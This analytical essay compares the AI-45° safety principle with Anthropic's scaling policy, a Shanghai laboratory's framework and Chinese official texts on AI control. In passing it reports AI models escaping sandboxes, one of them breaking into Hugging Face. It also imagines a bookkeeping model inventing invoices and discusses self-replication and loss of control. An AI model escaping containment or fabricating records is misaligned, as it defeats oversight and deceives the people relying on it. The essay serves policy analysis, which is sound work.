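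Other developers adopted much of this design. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison include deployment safeguards, and eleven include measures to protect a model's parameters. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. OpenAI, for example, said it would not release a model with "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and that a model with "Critical" capability would need safeguards even during development. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

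### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but relaxed the testing requirements. Anthropic removed a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the threshold, because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to know how large the margin should be. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

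Version 2.0 also changed how the policy treated self-replication. Previously, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own triggered stronger safeguards. Under version 2.0, it triggered more testing and faster preparation instead, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at the original threshold to require them. Two months later, Yang and colleagues put autonomous replication in their red zone.

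Anthropic had also missed some of its own requirements. It admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting good answers from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay. Publishing the lapses was useful because outsiders would have struggled to discover them. But Anthropic responded in part by relaxing the requirement it had missed.

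The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to have regardless of what its competitors do, and another that it thinks the whole industry needs. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally.

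For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry than it guarantees for itself. Its own plan is to extend protections as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends that the industry have protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some force, because withholding a dangerous model does little good if a rival releases a similar one a month later. It is also convenient for a company that makes money from its models, and critics see such reasoning as an excuse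 for racing.

Some promises to delay survive in an appendix on competitors, which dates from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first.
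- Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then at least match their protections.

If even one serious rival is careless, neither promise applies. "Highly capable" covers only models that cross a threshold for automating research, so a model's ability to help novices make biological weapons would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

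In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it achieved this in October, nearly three months early. Goals like this encourage a company to improve safety steadily, which is much of what Zhou asked for. But they are not hard commitments, and missing one would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

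### A threshold for the speed of progress

The threshold for automated research resembles the 45° line more than the others do, because it concerns a rate. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it met if capability is improving at twice the normal rate, or is expected to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

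Anthropic counts progress in multiples, as on a logarithmic scale, so "twice the rate" means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Zhou's chart doesn't specify whether progress should be counted this way.

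Even with a definition, the threshold was hard to apply, and Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. This is a reasonable way to identify runaway progress, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

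METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, against a threshold of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to mean much. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

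On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said the model probably did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the policy allows the company to act on expected progress. This is sensible for a warning, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows in test scores.

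### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down without an obvious requirement to do so. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

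Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His remark suggests that Anthropic did not have the clear lead that would have triggered its first promise to delay.

Anthropic's reasoning for the delay is closer to Zhou's than to the 2023 policy. The company compared its overall state of safety with the model it was about to build and judged that safety was behind. It did not say that a test had found a dangerous ability without a matching safeguard. In September, Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capability should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety, which would bring it closer to matched investment.

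Amodei and Zhou differ on the remedy. Zhou wants developers to speed up safety, and he includes an upper limit to warn them against holding capability back for too long. Amodei wants to slow capability as well. On the chart, either change makes a developer's path steeper. Slowing capability has the advantage that companies know how to do it, while more safety research may not produce results by a given date. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

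### Point by point

The table compares the 45° line with the laboratory's 2025 framework and with Anthropic's current policy.

| Question | 45° line | Laboratory's 2025 framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Safety falls behind capability | A model brings a named catastrophe within reach | A model gains a named dangerous ability, or AI progress speeds up sharply |
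| What must the developer do? | Raise safety until the two are roughly level | Strengthen safeguards in the yellow zone; suspend work in the red zone | Apply the planned safeguards and report on the remaining risk |
| Can safety be excessive? | Yes, if it stays above the line for long | No rule against it | No rule against it, but safeguards should be proportional |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Any developer that adopts it | Anthropic |
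| Who checks? | Nobody in particular | Mainly the developer's own committees | Company executives, with outside review in some cases |
| Must development stop? | No explicit rule | Development, deployment or both, in the red zone | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |

On a chart with dangerous ability along the bottom and safeguards up the side, the 45° line is a ramp, so every gain in ability calls for slightly better safeguards. A responsible scaling policy is a staircase, on which the required safeguards stay level until a model reaches a threshold and then jump. The staircase is easier to enforce because people only have to agree on whether a model has reached the next threshold. But a model just short of a threshold needs no more protection than one far below it, so a small testing error can matter a great deal. Zhou's ramp avoids the jump, but it requires accurate measurement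 at every point.

Anthropic has no upper limit on safety, but it has removed protections it considered unnecessary. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to that danger. This is a more usable version of Zhou's concern about excess. Anthropic argued that a specific safeguard did little about a specific threat, so a critic can dispute the argument without knowing where the model sits on a chart.

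Anthropic's policy binds the company, but the company can change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Zhou's principle applies to everyone without assigning specific duties. A law could give published policies more force, and California already has one. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Such a law might also encourage companies to write vague policies, which are harder to violate.

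Anthropic's policy is furthest ahead of the 45° line on outside checking. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an independent reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see the full version and publish a verdict. The trust approves the choice of reviewer and can ask for further reviews. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic went further that September, granting outside evaluators permanent access to the company.

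METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the research threshold shows that this arrangement can produce real criticism, but readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason for redacting it and also a commercial one.

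### One model under both approaches

Suppose a developer scores a new model's capability and safety out of 100 on Zhou's chart. Since the previous version, capability has risen from 60 to 70 and safety from 55 to 70. In an uplift trial, however, science graduates with no specialist training now get much further towards making a known biological weapon with the model than without it.

This is a success under the 45° line because the previous model was five points below the line and the new one is exactly on it. Safety has also improved faster than capability, so the developer passes whether the goal is equal levels or equal rates. If the developer raised only safety for another year, it would begin to approach Zhou's upper limit.

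The chart doesn't show the danger because the safety score is an average. If 20 of 1,000 test prompts concern biological weapons, a model that fails all 20 loses only two points, and better behaviour on the rest could easily hide the loss. Even a perfect result on those 20 would show only that the model refuses direct requests for such help, and it could still help anyone who found a jailbreak.

Under Anthropic's policy, the model needs the ASL-3 protections because it reached the lower biological threshold in the uplift trial. The 15-point improvement in safety does not change this requirement.

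Western policies differ from one another as much as from the 45° line on what a company must do if these safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still says it will have the safeguards, but it has not promised to stop if it doesn't, because the model does not automate research. Its executives would have to judge whether the benefits justified the risk. OpenAI's policy, as METR described it in December 2025, would forbid release until the company had sufficiently reduced the risk.

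Yang and colleagues would not have waved the model through either, but only because their list of five dangers includes assisting weapon development.

The 45° line can catch safety problems that fall below Anthropic's thresholds. Suppose a second model, a bookkeeping assistant, improves from 70 to 85 on capability while its safety falls from 70 to 60, because it has started to invent invoices when the accounts don't balance. The chart now shows a gap of 25 points where there was none. The model doesn't cross Anthropic's thresholds, because invented invoices don't threaten a catastrophe. Anthropic has other policies for lesser harms, so it wouldn't necessarily ignore the problem. But a scaling policy by itself would let ordinary safety decline for years as long as each model stayed below the thresholds.

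### The laboratory's framework and the Western policies

The laboratory's 2025 framework would treat both imagined models much as Anthropic's policy does. The bookkeeping assistant would stay in the green zone. The other model would be in at least the yellow zone, and in the red zone if a small group could realistically use it to carry out a biological attack.

The two documents describe risks in a similar way. Anthropic's lower biological threshold contains all three parts of E-T-C analysis. The threat source is a person or small group with a basic technical background, and the enabling capability is substantial help with making a weapon. The deployment environment is Anthropic's own products, or another computer if someone steals the model. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them. It depends on both what a system can do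 and how much access people give it, so the same model could meet this threshold in one company and not in another.

The two frameworks cover somewhat different dangers. The laboratory has red lines for cyber offence and large-scale persuasion. Anthropic's current list of thresholds includes neither, though METR's comparison counted cyber operations among the risks in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The laboratory tests for uncontrolled AI research as part of loss of control, while Anthropic gives automated research its own threshold.

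The larger difference is that Anthropic keeps control of its models by holding their parameters secret and guarding them against theft, while Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the parameters of its Intern models. The laboratory would therefore need different safeguards even if it copied Anthropic's biological threshold word for word.

The laboratory's framework now has a stricter written rule on stopping than Anthropic's policy. It requires a suspension when a model is in its red zone, whatever competitors are doing, as Anthropic's policy once did. Such a rule is easier to keep in a document that no company has adopted. Anthropic dropped its promise when it expected that keeping it might put it at a disadvantage, and a Chinese company that adopted the red zone could come under the same pressure.

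### How independent graders score the Western policies

The Western policies are more detailed than the 45° line, but they are not very good by the standards of other dangerous industries. Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%.

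They also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The table gives the same comparison for the four parts of the assessment.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
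| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established methods such as internal audit, but seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. Analysing risks looks harder, since even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, much as Zhou used "roughly 45°".

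Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies had written, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience of managing risk. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current version. That version might lose marks for its weaker promises to pause and gain some for its risk reports and outside reviews.

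The study does not grade the laboratory's framework, and its method would not fit well because it assesses what a company has committed to do. Its criticisms of discretion and weak independent oversight would still apply to the framework. The 45° line would do worse because it contains no tests or safeguards, though a one-sentence principle should not be expected to meet the study's criteria.

Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can weaken across the whole industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This criticism applies strongly to both sides, because Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on what its rivals do, and so do the lighter checks that Tse and colleagues recommend for weaker open models. Each rule is defensible for a single developer, but if every developer followed one, each could cite the others as a reason to do less, and the danger from their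 models could keep growing without anyone breaking a rule.

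## The 45° principle and Chinese government policy

No Chinese law or regulation requires developers to follow the AI-45° law. The main official statements on AI safety since Zhou's speech don't mention it, though several use similar language about balance.

Since 2023, binding rules have required anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public to register it with the government. Concordia AI describes a process much like licensing, in which regulators test the model against a bank of questions before launch, and both provincial and national officials must approve it. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems. The tests mostly concern discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values", so a developer can pass them without showing that a model's safety has kept up with its capability.

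Zhou's best chance of getting his principle applied is probably through the working group he chairs at TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. In January 2025 the committee published a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control and on the use of AI for cyberattacks. A standard that required more safety work for more capable models would apply part of the principle, even without naming it.

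### The older formula

Zhou's wording resembles a formula that Chinese leaders had used for years, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The national plan for 2021–25 applied it to grain, energy and finance. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, applies to AI a common variant that gives development and security "equal weight" (并重). Yao describes the task as seizing the opportunities of fast technical progress while guarding against disorderly development.

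Like the 45° line, the formula rules out imbalance in either direction. In July 2026, a commentator for Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, wrote that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. That September, Gu Yekai wrote in People's Daily that regulators should neither be absent nor overstep. Zhong Yan, writing for Qiushi's website, applied the idea to foreign governments, arguing that the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. On Zhou's chart, this would put the EU above the line, the United States below it, and China presumably near it.

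But the formula and the 45° line are about different things. "Development" in the formula means the country's progress, which doesn't require more capable models. Gu's evidence of development includes the spread of AI to more than 30% of larger manufacturers and the 600 million people who use generative AI. If another thousand factories install a two-year-old model, that counts as development, but the model's position on Zhou's chart stays the same. "Security" is also broader than model safety. A ministry that replaces American chips with Chinese ones may make the country more secure in the official sense without making the models that run on those chips any harder to jailbreak.

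Zhou added the claim that developers can and should make models safer as they make them more capable. He also added that safety lags behind capability, and anyone who accepts his chart showing this has to accept that something needs to change. The formula of coordinating development and security doesn't specify which is behind, so an official who thinks regulators have gone too far can cite it as easily as one who wants stricter rules.

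### Four official texts

The first text came from the party's Third Plenum, which opened on 15 July 2024, eleven days after Zhou's speech. The plenum called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and treated this as a matter of national security and public safety, along with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It did not name the 45° law. Such decisions take months to draft, so Zhou's speech probably did not influence the wording. A party study guide then explained that safety must not be sacrificed for development. This is more one-sided than Zhou's rule because it warns only against too little safety.

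The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It is a guidance document, unrelated to Shanghai AI Laboratory's similarly titled framework of July 2025. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, and that it grades risks and assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users. Lin describes the aim as advancing security and innovation "in equal measure", but does not mention Zhou or his law.

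Framework 2.0 also introduced a principle about trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It describes a risk that is unusually speculative for a government document. In the English version quoted by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, a future AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself and become self-aware. It could then seek power, with a risk of "competing with humanity for control". Self-copying and power seeking are also two of the five red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024.

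The laboratory at least helped explain this principle to the public. Wang Yingchun, who had described the 45° law in 2024 as a ratio of roughly 1:1, wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0 for the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to China Daily, he called the new version a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

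Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 had much more authority than either document. Xi said that China gives development and security equal weight. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary Chinese horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run from Stanford University, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said the speech contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) specifically in connection with AI.

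Party writers have repeated the image of the horse, which has the same two-sided meaning as the 45° line. Between July and December 2026, People's Daily and Qiushi ran at least six pieces on the speech's themes, and none mentions Zhou or his law.

Two of these writers make much the same argument as Zhou. Meng Fanzhe wrote in People's Daily in August about the OpenAI models that had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face. He said that AI's abilities keep expanding while safety governance may not be keeping up, and he praised some unnamed laboratories for trying to embed safety rules in the way agents make decisions. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, made an argument even closer to Zhou's on 1 December, calling for safety techniques to develop in step with AI and for safety to become a built-in property instead of an external addition. The similarity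 doesn't show that Zhang got the idea from Zhou, because Chinese cybersecurity engineers were already talking about "built-in" (内生) security before 2024.

Qiushi published its strongest warning on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

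That warning takes up one sentence in a long article. Qing gives more space to forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons, and the concentration of AI in rich countries, which have 87% of large models according to World Bank figures. Qing's proposals include making innovation and risk control advance in step (同步推进), which sounds like the equal-rates version of the 45° line. Qing also calls coordinating development and security a "bottom-line consensus", but doesn't mention the law itself. For international cooperation, Qing would start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health, to build trust before attempting anything harder.

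### Zhou's restatements in 2026

Zhou made his argument in an article for *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reported in June that he wanted China to stop treating safety as an afterthought. He complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later.

He had said this in 2024, but it is more pointed in a magazine from the Cyberspace Administration, which helps to run the registration system. That system tests models that companies have already built, so if late checks are the problem, the government's main check is also too late. The regulator was evidently willing to print an adviser's criticism, but that is far short of adopting his advice.

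Zhou made his mountain-climbing comparison in July, in the interview that Fan and Jiang published two days after Xi's speech. The axes of his 2024 chart were capability and safety, but in the interview he spoke of development and safety (发展和安全), the same pair as in the state's formula. He said people used to see those two as a tug-of-war. He also praised the leadership for sticking to the formula with rare consistency, while American policy swings between the parties and European governments disagree.

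This makes his idea easier for officials to accept, because it now sounds like an explanation of something they already believe. They can also accept it more easily without changing anything. The most useful part of the 2024 speech was the claim that safety is far behind, and the image of a careful climber leaves that out.

The climbing metaphor isn't quite the same rule as the 45° line, either. Read literally, it is stricter, because a climber needs firm ground at every step, while Zhou allowed short-run departures from the line. It is also more lenient in one respect, since Zhou warned only against standing still for the sake of safety, and a climber who carries more rope than necessary may be slow but is still climbing. Zhou didn't say what the climber should do when there is no firm ground ahead.

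At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car, whereas Zhou has told TIME that safety is not a brake on innovation. They may not disagree much, since good brakes let people drive faster. But brakes also slow a car when necessary, and Zhou seems keener than Ding to avoid suggesting that AI development may need to slow down.

In the same interview, Zhou separated two kinds of risk. AI is risky as a tool, because the skills that let it repair software flaws also let it attack networks. It is also risky as a "cognitive subject" (认知主体), something that thinks for itself, and he was describing this second risk with his tiger cub comparison. Few of the official texts are this clear about the distinction, and analysts have spent much of their effort trying to work out which kind of risk the leadership means.

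### The law as a Chinese contribution

State media have promoted the 45° law by name, mostly as something China can offer the world. In an August 2025 article for Xinhua Silk Road, a service of the state news agency, Dai Linlin presents it as a Chinese solution to a global problem and links it to an "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance between security and performance. Dai reports that Zhou spoke about the laboratory's safety work at the International Dialogues in Venice in September 2024. Lu Chaochao, another scientist at the laboratory, presented the law and the techniques behind it at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Dai says these ideas have been well received abroad and have strengthened a broad consensus on AI safety.

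The evidence for that consensus is thin. Dai shows that Chinese scientists explained the law at international meetings, but names no foreign government, company or institute that has adopted it. Chinese scientists also took ideas from abroad. Yang and colleagues took their yellow line from the statement that the Venice participants signed, and the causal ladder draws on the work of Judea Pearl, who is based in the United States. The law looks more like a product of international exchange than of Eastern philosophy, and that is arguably more to its credit.

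Dai's account of the laboratory's practical work is more substantial. Nearly a hundred large models had gone through safety evaluations on its testing platform, and it had trained more than 200 important Shanghai companies. It also led the creation of a centre for evaluating medical models with over 30 of the city's hospitals. Dai describes this work as turning the law into a public good. The services would be just as useful without the 45° law, but they give the laboratory regular contact with companies that might otherwise ignore it.

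The laboratory's official standing is also clear from the science forum it ran at the 2026 conference, since Long and Wang list the science ministry as the forum's guiding body. Zhou therefore has access to officials, a role in writing standards and favourable coverage, but the state has not endorsed his principle.

### What the leadership fears losing control of

The language of balance is weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders worry about uncontrolled AI, because they used it long before they had any reason to worry. References to loss of control are better evidence, but they are ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI. People generally understand it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on who is supposed to be controlling what.

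Framework 2.0 uses the word in at least two ways. One refers to the self-copying AI that competes with humanity. The other, in a passage that Tsinghua CISS reproduces in Chinese, refers to knowledge of missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which a model might acquire in training and pass to terrorists. In this second sense, the knowledge gets out of control, even if the model is perfectly obedient.

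Arcesati is cautious about Xi's speech because, as she told DigiChina, "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks "loss of control" probably means AI systems that go wrong, but thinks it unclear whether the leadership shares the worries of the international AI safety community. A party essay published the day before the speech suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgement and power.

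Her best clue that Xi might be worried about the models themselves is his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. Zhang's article in People's Daily weakens this clue a little, because its examples of inherent and application risks are hallucinations, misuse of data and deepfakes, and it puts harm to public safety from an out-of-control system under secondary risks. This is one provincial academic's reading and doesn't settle what Xi meant, but it shows that a party writer can quote the phrase without thinking of a model with its own aims.

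Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees more of a change. She noted that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks, if at all, and that Xi now gave it a prominent place. She thinks Chinese officials saw the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged, but no longer can. Leaders also have commercial and diplomatic reasons to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. Lu left open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The emphasis on safety isn't entirely new, since Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, six months before Zhou's speech.

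The November article in Qiushi is harder to explain as ordinary security language because it refers to an AI's own goals. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Sheehan's opinion carries some weight here because he also warned against reading *anquan* as the safety of AI systems. However, jacquesthibs notes that the passage may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that it contains no call to slow down. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 as a loose phrase for a burst of intelligence, without the technical sense of AI that improves itself faster and faster. But under either translation, Qing describes AI with unexpected goals that threatens human survival.

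Other officials have been more worried about threats to the party. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be an immediate threat to party rule and political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argued that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, treats China's AI race as inseparable from preserving the party's control.

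These readings can all be right, since a government can fear both dissidents who use chatbots and AI systems that make plans of their own. A minister of state security could be expected to write about political threats, so Chen's essay is weak evidence of what the rest of the leadership thinks. Writers in the party press also differ. Gu wrote in September that AI has no consciousness and that its risks depend on the people who use it. Two months later, Qing warned in Qiushi about the goals AI might develop. Zhong had already used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips to explain, in July, how a system could do enormous damage without malice.

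It seems likely that some Chinese leaders are now seriously concerned about uncontrolled AI, though usually less than about misuse, political stability and foreign competition. Rules would be better evidence of this concern than speeches. In DigiChina's forum, Lu described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Testing whether a model can copy itself would suggest concern about control, because a government that cares only about political content has no reason to check for that.

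## The objection that the principle permits continued racing

Racing means pushing capability forward quickly for fear that a rival will get there first. One objection to the AI-45° law is that every developer could accept it and carry on racing. The argument has five steps:

1. The law tells developers to raise safety until it matches capability. It doesn't tell them to hold capability back in the meantime.
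2. It treats too much safety as a fault if the excess lasts.
3. It binds nobody, and nobody checks who is following it.
4. Developers who fear falling behind go as fast as the rules allow.
5. A developer can therefore cite the law and go as fast as before.

Few people, if any, have published this argument against the law itself. Logogram, the law's most detailed critic, criticizes how the causal ladder sorts techniques, not the law's lack of a duty to wait. Logogram's essay even credits Zhou with acting on his words by supporting safety research.

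Critics of American companies make the argument more readily. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, dismisses Anthropic's safety commitments as worthless while the company pursues AI that can improve itself. He says that if Anthropic is serious, it should stop at once and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

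The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Elon Musk of xAI agreed and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. The article objected that their companies were still accelerating in computing power and new models, and concluded that they wanted to protect their market dominance. The newspaper had its own reasons to think badly of American companies, but it is fair to judge a developer by what it builds rather than by the principle it endorses.

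### What the objection shows

The premise that the law binds nobody is true. Yang and colleagues end their paper with four governance measures: managing AI systems from development to retirement, involving many interested groups, aiming governance at the public good, and treating AI safety as a global public good. None of these measures requires anyone to delay anything.

The premise about too much safety matters less for now, since by Zhou's account the whole field is far below the line.

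Even if all its premises are true, the objection is a weaker criticism of the AI-45° law than it sounds. A seat belt law doesn't prohibit speeding, but that is no reason to oppose it. The AI-45° law does harm only if developers or officials cite it as a reason to reject something stricter.

So far there is little sign that the law is being used to justify racing. State media praise it, but no company seems to have cited it to defend a release, and opponents of a slowdown have simpler arguments. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, who told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "Development is paramount". Gao wants regulators to make AI trustworthy instead of holding it back. Zhou would probably agree with much of that, but Gao's argument doesn't depend on the 45° line.

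### Four replies

Defenders of the law can point to the laboratory's 2025 framework, which requires a developer to suspend work on a model in the red zone. This is a real duty to wait, but it comes from the framework, not the law, and a developer can satisfy it by suspending only deployment. It also begins only when a catastrophe is within reach, so two companies could race each other through the green and yellow zones without breaching it.

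The boundary of the red zone may also be hard to enforce. jacquesthibs reports that Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework's companion for open-weight models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Beijing red line applies only to self-improvement without human approval and assistance, so the company could comply by having a person approve each step. But that approval would be a weak safeguard if the person couldn't understand what the model was doing.

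Another reply is that safety research needs capable models. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its testers if it is too weak to deceive them, and techniques that work on a weak model may fail on a strong one. The laboratory's own work gives this some support. Yang and colleagues place OpenAI's o1 partly in the reflectable layer because it reviews its developer's policies while reasoning, which requires a model that reasons well. A long halt in 2023 might have delayed this technique as well as the dangers.

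This is a good argument for having some capable models to study, but a much weaker one for building the next model as fast as possible. Researchers already have plenty of worrying behaviour to study. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Researchers need time to understand how that happened, and racing gives them less. If a new model arrives every few months, they may finish studying one only after most users have moved to its successor. Not every company needs its own frontier model for this research, as long as developers give outside researchers enough access.

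The third reply is political. A principle that rejects delay can win allies in a country that prizes growth, where a call for a pause would fail. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China's leaders have signalled concern about AI safety but put innovation and economic growth first. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that when American executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". China Daily responded to the same calls with an article titled *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). Many people in China find warnings of AI doom remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

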